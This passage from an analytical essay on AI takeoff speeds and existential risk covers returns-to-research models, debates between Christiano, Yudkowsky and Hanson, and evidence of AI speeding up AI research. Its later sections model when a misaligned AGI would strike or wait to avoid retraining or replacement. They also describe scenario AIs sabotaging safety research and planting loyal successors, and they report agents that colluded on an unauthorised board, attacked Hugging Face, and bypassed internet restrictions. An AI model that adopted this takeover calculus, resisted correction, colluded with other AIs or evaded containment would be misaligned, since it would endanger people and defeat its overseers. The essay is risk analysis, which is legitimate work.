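Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and it would double if people's own output grew even slightly. This take-off is therefore slow by the test. But about two-thirds of the four-year increase comes in the fourth year, so governments that waited for clear economic evidence would have a year or two to react.

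Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch, because AI could become impossible to stop before the economy speeds up. A company might keep its best system for its own research, and a system secretly preparing an attack would add nothing to output. Christiano's test is therefore a better measure of how much warning people would get from the economy than of how soon AI would become dangerous.

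### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

When AI does AI research, better AI means more and better researchers, which speeds up progress. But researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work.

The *returns parameter*, r, compares the two effects. It is the number of times the performance of AI software doubles when the total research on it doubles. A doubling in performance means, for example, that the same computers can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI.

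Suppose that AI does all the research. To double the software once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

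Economists often write this as an equation for the rate at which ability, A, improves:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Under the assumptions above, the exponent *p* is 2 − 1/r, so it passes 1 when r does. When *p* is above 1, ability in the equation reaches infinity on a particular date. This is the mathematical idea behind the phrase "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1965.

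If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one is 20% shorter, r is about 1.5. The first three doublings take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, and the first ten take

12 × (1 − 0.8^10) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 54 months

By then the software is about a thousand times better, and the tenth doubling has taken only seven weeks. If the pattern continued without interruption, the software would double infinitely many times by month 60. The next table shows how long ten doublings take for other values of r, again assuming the first takes 12 months.

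| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 years and 3 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 4 years and 4 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2 years and 8 months |

### What would compress this to weeks

No value of r can bring these totals down to weeks, because the first doubling alone takes a year. If each doubling were 20% shorter than the last, ten doublings would fit into four weeks only if the first took about six days. The tenth would then take about 20 hours.

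How close real research is to such a pace depends on its starting speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses an estimate that the efficiency of AI software triples every year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. If the first AI researchers made progress eight times faster than that, the next doubling would take about four weeks, and with r at 1.2, ten doublings would take about six months. To complete all ten in four weeks, the AI researchers would have to make progress about 50 times faster from the start.

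Even then, they might have to wait for each new model to finish training. An improvement can speed up later research only once it is in use. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time it takes to make an improvement and put it to use the *generation time*. This ranges from seconds for changes to the tools and instructions around a model, to months for better training, to decades for a new way of printing chips. Ord doubts that the quick changes alone could lead very far, because each affects only a small part of the process.

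If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, ability can still grow extremely fast, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. Suppose each doubling takes one generation and no generation can be shorter than three months. In the example with r at about 1.5, this limit hardly affects the first ten doublings, which take 56 months instead of 54, but the first twenty take 86 months instead of 59.

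With a limit of three months, a four-week take-off would be over before a single new model was ready. The AI would have to improve an existing model or find a way to train new ones in days. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think something like this is possible. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they argue that software improvements could start a runaway feedback loop even without more computer chips. They accept that training a model from scratch takes months and that experiments need a lot of computing power. But better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so waiting times might keep falling.

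Ord expects progress to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, continue for a while at a steady machine pace, and slow down as it approaches some limit. He warns that this could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade's progress every year.

This all assumes that an AI would want a better successor. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is much less likely than people assume. An AI that built a smarter one would face the same problem we do, since the new AI might not share its goals. This is a good reason for a misaligned AI to hesitate, but it may not slow the research much, because AI systems are already helping to build better ones when companies tell them to.

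### Estimates of the returns

Forethought, where Davidson works, published the best-known estimates of r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, while at 3.6 it takes about 40% less time. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. Even ten years of progress in one year would be far too slow to reach superintelligence within weeks, unless AGI was already very close to superintelligence when it arrived.

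One reader worried that people would mistake such formal calculations for evidence. The reader said that half the inputs to one of the estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess.

Researchers can also estimate r from history, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year:

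ln(3) / ln(3) = 1

This is exactly at the threshold, so small errors in the data could change whether the model predicts an explosion. The same paper lists other estimates, in which efficiency grows 2.5-fold or tenfold a year. If the amount of research still triples each year, these give r values of 0.8 and 2.1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied computer vision, game-playing AI and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and their estimates also fell on both sides of 1. Their measures of how much research was done and what it achieved were very imperfect.

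Adding AI researchers without adding computers may also speed up progress less than history suggests, because AI companies in the past hired more people and bought more computers at the same time. About 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce its public models. If AI suddenly supplied a million extra researchers, they would have to share the existing computers.

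This could be enough to prevent an explosion. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers, with no extra computers, increases the effective amount of research by only 41%, and that r is 1.5. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/1.5) / 1.41 ≈ 1.12

times as long as the last, so progress slows down. In the earlier example, with the same r, it sped up. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how well extra researchers can replace computers. They analysed the data in two ways. One suggested that researchers can replace computers fairly well, and the other that research needs both.

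More computers would help, but someone has to pay for, build and power them. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that faster research doesn't remove these obstacles. Better AI might help overcome them by earning money that companies can spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. That is very fast for an economy, but six years is about eighty times as long as four weeks.

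### Whether weaker systems would come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano makes a case for a slow take-off that does not depend on r. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it will already transform the economy and warfare. He expects years rather than months to pass between AI that makes the economy grow by 50% a year and AI that makes it double.

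If Christiano is right, the first AGI will appear in a world that already has many systems nearly as good. Companies will have used them to find security flaws, and governments will have seen some of them misbehave. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the two sides disagree mostly about this period before AGI.

Yudkowsky thinks the weaker versions may exist without doing much. Scientists in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 by piling up uranium and graphite. An hour before the chain reaction could sustain itself, the pile was almost good enough but produced no useful power. Similarly, he says, the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than their first one.

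A chain reaction changes abruptly at a threshold. If each event causes 0.9 further events on average, one event leads to ten in total. At 0.99 it leads to a hundred, and at 1 the total has no limit. AI research could have a similar threshold, and crossing one is most dangerous when nobody knows where it is. The Chicago scientists knew roughly when their pile would reach its threshold, and they shut the reaction down within minutes.

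Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he says the key question is how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, yet humans developed the technology to reach the Moon. He argues that a modest improvement in an AI might therefore make an enormous difference to what it can do. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so it could easily have missed a simple improvement that made technology possible. He argues that AI companies are looking for such improvements and would probably find them earlier, while their systems were still weak.

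Christiano has never been certain of his view. In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, he put the chance of a fast take-off, by his own test, at about 30%.

### One inventor or many

A fast take-off would be most dangerous if one AI left all the others behind. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, and the debate was later published as a book. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that makes tools, uses them to make better tools, and expects to take over the world economy. He argued that a sensible investor would not believe it. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had hoped his team could use computers to get better at building computers. Much of what he foresaw came true, but the benefits spread across the whole industry.

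Hanson thinks progress comes from many small ideas, which competitors copy or buy from each other. Yudkowsky answered that better tools had never improved the human brain, which still had to design the next tools, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to design.

Eighteen years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. Modern AI took vast amounts of data, money and computing, and several companies have stayed close behind the leader, as Hanson would expect. But the best systems are general and learned many skills from the same training, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

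Competition would protect us less if progress sped up. If software quality doubles every six months, a company three months ahead of its rival has software about 1.4 times as good. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the software eight times as good.

### A new kind of algorithm

Most of the estimates of r assume that future AI will improve in roughly the way today's does. But Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that today's language models won't become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a much more powerful learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden take-off.) He guesses that once such an AI does anything impressive, superintelligence might be no more than 30 person-years of research away.

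That much work would take thirty people a year, or a thousand AI copies 11 days at human speed if they divided it perfectly and never had to wait for an experiment. Byrnes also expects the new algorithm to need relatively little computing power. By the time someone finds it, the world will have huge data centres built for less efficient AI, so an AI that gained access to them could immediately run an enormous number of copies of itself.

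This is one of the few arguments that could make a take-off of weeks plausible, because if it is right, AI would need less research and fewer new chips to improve. The human brain shows that an algorithm of this kind can exist, but the first version might not work well. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and getting from there to ChatGPT took another five years and vastly more computing. A child with a human brain also needs years to become a competent engineer. Byrnes's AI might learn faster from stored text and simulations, but it would still have to learn some things from experiments.

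Measurements of today's models can't refute or support Byrnes's view, since he agrees that these models won't lead to superintelligence. No data supports his guess of 30 person-years.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

There is now some direct evidence about AI of the present kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is giving AI a growing share of its AI development work, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much AI research consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data or starting experiments, and that agents can now handle tasks of that length. He estimated a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such an AI might still take as long as people do to build one, so his estimate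 is not a forecast of a fast take-off.

AI is also getting better at choosing the next step in research. Cunningham and colleagues report a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In September it described how AI was speeding up its research, and its chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

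Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is enough for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more people or computers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

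To see whether they do, the paper compares two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The gain per point was then

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9%

At 15% per point, research would have become about nine times as productive. At 9% per point, each doubling would take about 36% longer than the last if the company stopped adding people and chips. The paper concludes that self-sustaining acceleration is not happening now.

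The engineers' estimates were probably too high, as the authors acknowledge. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% per point. The feedback would then have to be about three and a half to seven times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam reaches a similar figure of five to ten times. He still expects very rapid progress, but no sudden jump to superintelligence.

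But these are averages over more than a year, and the feedback is getting stronger. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, such as data or computing.

METR has since examined Anthropic's progress more closely. It found that progress sped up in late 2025, and that faster growth in training computing was not the reason, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't easily check this, because METR used private data and Anthropic's own measure of ability. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has sped up, but find that each further step costs more than the last,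 which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

These findings are compatible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that AI can improve quickly for reasons other than its own progress, such as increased spending by a company. AI can also pass the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up. So the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't prove that an explosion has begun, and slow growth in some other measure wouldn't prove that one is far away.

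### An explosion in some abilities but not others

Even a real intelligence explosion might not produce the kind of AI that could kill everyone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. But while a computer can check a proof at once, it can't check whether a model has better judgement about people or would do well in an unfamiliar laboratory.

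Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve rapidly soon in easily checked tasks than in everything at once. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Much of a plan to kill everyone would consist of tasks that a computer cannot check.

Uneven progress can stall AI research too. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and that AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls to

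0.5 + 0.5 / 1,000 ≈ 0.5

so training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, until AI learned to improve the second process.

The same paper notes that an AI with narrow skills could discover a way for models to learn new things from far fewer examples, which could quickly turn a lead in a few skills into a lead in many. Such a discovery would resemble Byrnes's new algorithm, except that an AI would have made it.

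Ord thinks that no measurement of feedback over a limited period can prove whether an explosion will happen, because the returns may change later. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long each generation of AI takes to build, and especially how long its two main stages of training take. If those stages still took months when the first AGI arrived, the AGI would need some other way to become much more intelligent within weeks.

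## Whether an AGI would wait, and what the delay would change

An AGI that could not become much more intelligent within weeks would have to choose between attacking with its existing abilities and waiting until it was stronger. The sceptic of 2022 expected it to wait, perhaps for years, and thought the delay would give people time to protect themselves. But people might also use that time to replace the AGI, so waiting would be risky for it too.

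### When waiting pays

Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AGI. A failed attack is worth 0, and so is replacement by a system with other goals, or retraining that changes its own. Let *h* be the chance that people replace or retrain it during the next year. It should then wait a year if

(1 − h) × next year's chance of success > this year's chance of success

An AGI might have a 30% chance of success if it strikes now and a 60% chance if it strikes next year. If *h* is 40%, waiting gives it a 0.6 × 60% = 36% chance of success, so it waits. If *h* is 60%, waiting gives it only a 0.4 × 60% = 24% chance, so it strikes now. The chances are equal when *h* is 50%.

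The AGI faces the same choice every year. In the table, its assumed chance of success is 30% now and 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% in the following four years.

| Chance of replacement each year | Best time to attack | Overall chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | After 3 years | 66% |
| 20% | After 2 years | 51% |
| 40% | After 1 year | 36% |
| 60% | At once | 30% |

Replacing AI systems often would therefore make an attack come sooner but make it less likely to succeed. Companies already do this. Anthropic, for example, went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 5.5 in September. The commenter with the fourteen-step plan warned under *Why I don't believe in doom* that an AGI that waited would give people time to build a rival with different goals, or to delete it "in favor of the next nightly build".

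The threat of retraining is a problem for the sceptic's fifth premise, that an AGI that wants to survive would hold back. Caution only makes sense for an AGI that has something to lose. If a company is going to retrain an AGI tomorrow, even a plan with a 1% chance of success serves the AGI's present goals better than doing nothing, though the attack would probably fail.

An AGI would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successor to share its goals. Suppose that *h* is 60%, but the successor has a 50% chance of sharing the AGI's goals. The chance of a real loss is then only 30%, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 60% = 42%, and the AGI waits after all.

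A fast take-off would also favour waiting, though not for long. A 40% risk of replacement each year is about 1% a week, so an AGI with a 30% chance of success would wait another week if that would raise its chance above 30.3%. If it were improving quickly, it would strike only when its progress slowed, which might be just a few weeks later.

All of this assumes that the AGI can estimate its chances. One that overestimated its strength would attack too early, and people might survive and learn from the attack.

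### A settlement with humans

Under this rule, the AGI gets nothing unless it wins. People might change its decision by offering it something for keeping the peace, such as a guaranteed supply of computing power to use as it likes. In the example above, a settlement worth 0.4 to the AGI would be better than striking now (0.3) or waiting with *h* at 40% (0.36).

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, studies such settlements with a standard model from the study of war. Two sides are competing for a fixed stock of resources, and fighting would destroy some of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20%, each can expect

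0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40%. The model therefore predicts peace unless something prevents a deal, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks that two obstacles would be especially serious between humans and AI.

One is disagreement about who would win. If humans and the AI each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of what is at stake by fighting, and no split can give both sides 56%. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because test scores don't translate into chances of military victory and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Humans may also be overconfident, since many doubt that AI systems could ever be more than obedient tools.

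The other problem is that the AI is getting stronger. In the earlier example, the AGI's chance of victory rises from 30% to 60% in a year. Humans can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% from fighting now. Next year the AGI could expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% from fighting and would accept no less in a deal, which leaves at most 52% for humans. If that division then lasted for decades, humans would do better to fight now than to accept a deal that the AGI could renegotiate in a year. An AGI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Goldstein gives the human example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a weapon. A deal about an off switch has the same problem, because accepting the switch would weaken the AI.

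Goldstein doubts that either side could keep a war limited once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

### Trading instead of promising

The two sides can't rely on a contract not to fight. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that if an AI broke such a contract by destroying humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. Threats of punishment would not help either, because a misaligned AI already expects people to shut it down. Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may delete it at any time.

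They describe this situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. For humans, "attacking" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
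| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI could then sell people a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes would be small. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both sides will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

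This works only if the AI expects the trading to last. Suppose they trade once a day, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that something ends the arrangement, such as a change in the law. The AI can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, so attacking is still worth more. For trading to be worth more, the AI would need to expect it to last over four and a half years, so an AI that fears replacement within months would not be tempted to trade instead of attacking.

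Even when trade is worth more than war, an AI that expected people to attack would still want to strike first, and people would reason the same way. Salib and Goldstein think the new rights would help by signalling that humans intended to cooperate.

They also consider the danger that an AI would use its earnings to become strong enough to win a war easily, in which case the rights would only have postponed the war and made it worse. They suggest forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and they would not give them a right to privacy or to copy themselves. People could also build an off switch, which would make an attack riskier for the AI even if it worked only some of the time.

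None of this would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no effort or risk. Goldstein compares that case to humans stepping on ant hills, and in his paper with Salib he writes that we are dead whether or not we grant such systems rights. Settlement is therefore better suited to the first AGI, which may be roughly as capable as people, than to a superintelligence.

### What the AI waits for in two stories of disaster

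People who expect AI to kill everyone have also imagined it waiting. In *AI 2027*, the main misaligned system, Agent-4, appears in September 2027. It runs as 300,000 copies that think about 50 times as fast as humans, so each copy does about a year's thinking every week. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from those of its makers, but it does not try to escape its data centre because it has more to gain by staying.

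Agent-4's company trusts it with more and more work, including the design of its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to build a successor that is loyal to it but appears loyal to the company. It also holds back research that would lead to its replacement, and the small part of safety research that might expose it. These actions lower *h* in the rule above and make replacement less of a loss for Agent-4.

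The scenario reaches full superintelligence in December 2027. In the ending where the race continues, the AI waits until people have built enough robots for it to manage without them, and it kills them in mid-2030. That is about two years and nine months after Agent-4 appears, even though the scenario assumes that AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes and begins killing people while it still needs others to work for it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of changes made for a video version, mentions that the book's pandemic comes in several waves. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to robots to do the work of the dead, which gives Sable the industry it lacks. Unlike the AI in *AI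 2027*, Sable starts killing before it is self-sufficient, though it still has to become self-sufficient before it kills the last survivors.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* imagines a third version, in which a misaligned AI spends a few years persuading countries to automate their economies and armies. It calls automating the economy the hard part, and killing people comparatively easy. All three versions are fiction, so they aren't evidence of how long a real AI would take, but they show that someone can expect extinction without expecting it within weeks of the first AGI.

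### Two weeks or two years

The sceptic tells an imaginary opponent that it "matters dearly" whether doom takes two years or two weeks, because people could use the extra time to build other AGIs and put them to work on safety.

The arithmetic supports this if people are trying to catch or replace the AGI. If their chance of succeeding is 40% each year, they have about a 2% chance within two weeks and a 64% chance within two years. If the yearly chance is only 5%, they have about a 10% chance within two years. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that extra time could be significant, but only if humanity uses it to change course.

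However, this arithmetic is about an AGI that *needs* two years. An AGI that could attack now would *choose* to wait only if it expected the delay to help it more than it helped people. In the first example, waiting a year raised its overall chance of takeover from 30% to 36%. A chosen delay is therefore good news for people only if the AGI has misjudged, perhaps because it doesn't know how quickly they are improving their defences. The sceptic overlooks this by treating both kinds of delay as good news.

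The sceptic's plan for the extra time also has a gap. When the opponent objects that the other AGIs would kill us too, the sceptic replies that the argument has already ruled this out. But the argument shows at most that they would not kill everyone quickly, so they could all be waiting to do it later.

A hostile AGI might even control its supposed rivals. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggests that it could secretly break into other companies and install copies of itself while people still believed the systems were separate. Rival AIs might also make a deal with each other. The same post expects strongly superhuman AIs to be better at making credible commitments to each other than to humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes ways they might do this, such as using tools that inspect an AI's inner workings to confirm that it will keep its word.

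People could perhaps use such tools too, and cooperation between AIs isn't certain. One reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* denied that AIs would inevitably unite against humanity merely because they were smarter than people. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't agree to rush him together. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs to make it harder for them to coordinate. Companies today instead run many thousands of copies of one model.

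A commenter on the sceptic's post objected to setting AGIs to work on safety, arguing that making an AGI safe may be much harder than finding a reliable way to kill humanity, so the AGIs would solve the second problem first. The sceptic denied that anyone had shown this, and proposes making AGIs compete and shutting down any that offer a solution without a proof that humans can check. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody has yet expressed "this system will not harm people" as a mathematical statement. A misaligned AGI would also have good reason to do as Agent-4 does and produce safety research that is useful except where it matters.

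Better defences don't depend on solving that problem. According to the book's website, governments could require laboratories that make DNA to check for anything known to be dangerous, and a major cybersecurity effort could leave AIs fewer places to hide. Measures like these reduce the AGI's chance of success next year, which makes waiting less attractive to it. People would gain most by putting them in place before the first AGI arrives.

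The sceptic was not convinced that containing an AGI would solve the alignment problem, but complained that believers in doom dismiss containment research because they assume an AGI would always escape. Evidence of how well one company's containment worked became public in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. The attack was not an attempt to take over anything, and nobody died.

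In some ways the attack supports the sceptic. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it by 16 July, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them. People survived something alarming done by an AI system and could study what had gone wrong. This is the kind of learning Yudkowsky thinks we will not get after the first critical failure.

It also supports the other side. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, which counts against relying on AIs to restrain each other, although these agents came from one company and about 500 did not join in. OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible, so a system that could do serious harm in a few days would not have needed to hide for longer than these agents did.

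The agents did not wait for a better moment. By the rule above, they had little reason to, because their test would soon be over. Failed attacks of this kind are evidence about impatient AI systems. A patient system would leave no failed attack to investigate, and while it waited, its behaviour would look the same as a safe system's.

OpenAI's responses were real but short. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training of OpenAI's latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses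 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the next version of Astra, planned for October.

Governments moved more slowly. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. New York's binding law on the most advanced AI takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state had settled its terms months before the attack (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November, four months after the attack, Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance of a takeover if companies rush.

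So people did not ignore the warning, but they were cautious for only a few weeks, and the sceptic's two years would require a sustained effort. The attack was also easy to recognise as a warning, because another company had been hacked. In *AI 2027*, the evidence against Agent-4 comes partly from tools that detect when it is thinking about deception. These tools also give false alarms, so the company can dismiss every alarm. The scenario has a second ending in which the United States acts on the same evidence by slowing down and bringing in outside oversight, and humanity survives.

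### Losing control without an attack

A long delay might also give people time to hand over control to AI themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI plotted against us. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could keep growing while depending less on what people want.

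A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax and robots filled the army, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. People could hand over control gradually, without any single decision looking like surrender. A firm that kept its human managers might lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that refused to automate its army might fear its neighbours.

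This process would be slow, so it doesn't support the claim that an AGI could kill everyone within weeks, and people could reverse its early stages. But it weakens the idea that every year without an attack makes us safer. In *AI 2027*, people take each week without treachery as a reason for more trust, and by 2030 their political institutions are too compromised to resist. If an AGI waited another year to strike, such trust would raise its chance of success at no risk to it, and eventually it might already control everything.

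## What stated probabilities of extinction mean

People often express the danger of AI as a single percentage, called *p(doom)*. Two people who both say 10% may still disagree, because one may mean the death of every human by 2036 and the other a loss of human control at some unspecified time.

### Different figures for different events

Some of the best-known estimates come from individuals and others from groups. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, subject experts debated threats to humanity with *superforecasters*, people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests. A panel of AI experts answered a related question in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 published AI researchers in December 2024 but did not release the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem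 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | About 10% |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun | By 2025 | "Doom", undefined | None | Less than 0.01% |
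| Roman Yampolskiy | By 2025 | "Doom", undefined | None | 99.9% |
| Tournament superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts (median) | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Expert panel (median) | Mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |

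None of these figures is the probability of people dying within weeks. Only the expert panel's question has a time limit for the deaths, which is five years, and it includes outcomes in which up to 7.5 billion people survive.

Hubinger was giving his own view and not Anthropic's, as the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" for the same event, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Amodei's range sounds similar but covers much more than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that something might go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could describe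 a disaster that most people survive.

Lists of p(doom) figures tend to lose these distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the source of the figures for LeCun and Yampolskiy, warns that definitions of "doom" vary, but still prints everyone's number in one column. The numbers also differ between sources. Axios gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99% rather than 99.9%, which makes survival ten times less likely. One list gives Hinton's figure as 10–20%, while another, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), gives 50%. Hinton explained this gap in 2024, when he said that his own estimate was above 50% but that he gave 10–20% in public to take account of people who disagreed with him.

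One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome in question. In a post from April 2023, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in those ten years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only the 46% figure.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

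The AI researchers' median of 10% was up from 5% in 2023. A quarter of them gave at least 25%, so the mean, 18.3%, is well above the median. Only about one in ten of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

Another group can give a very different answer. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the same question, and their mean answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most.

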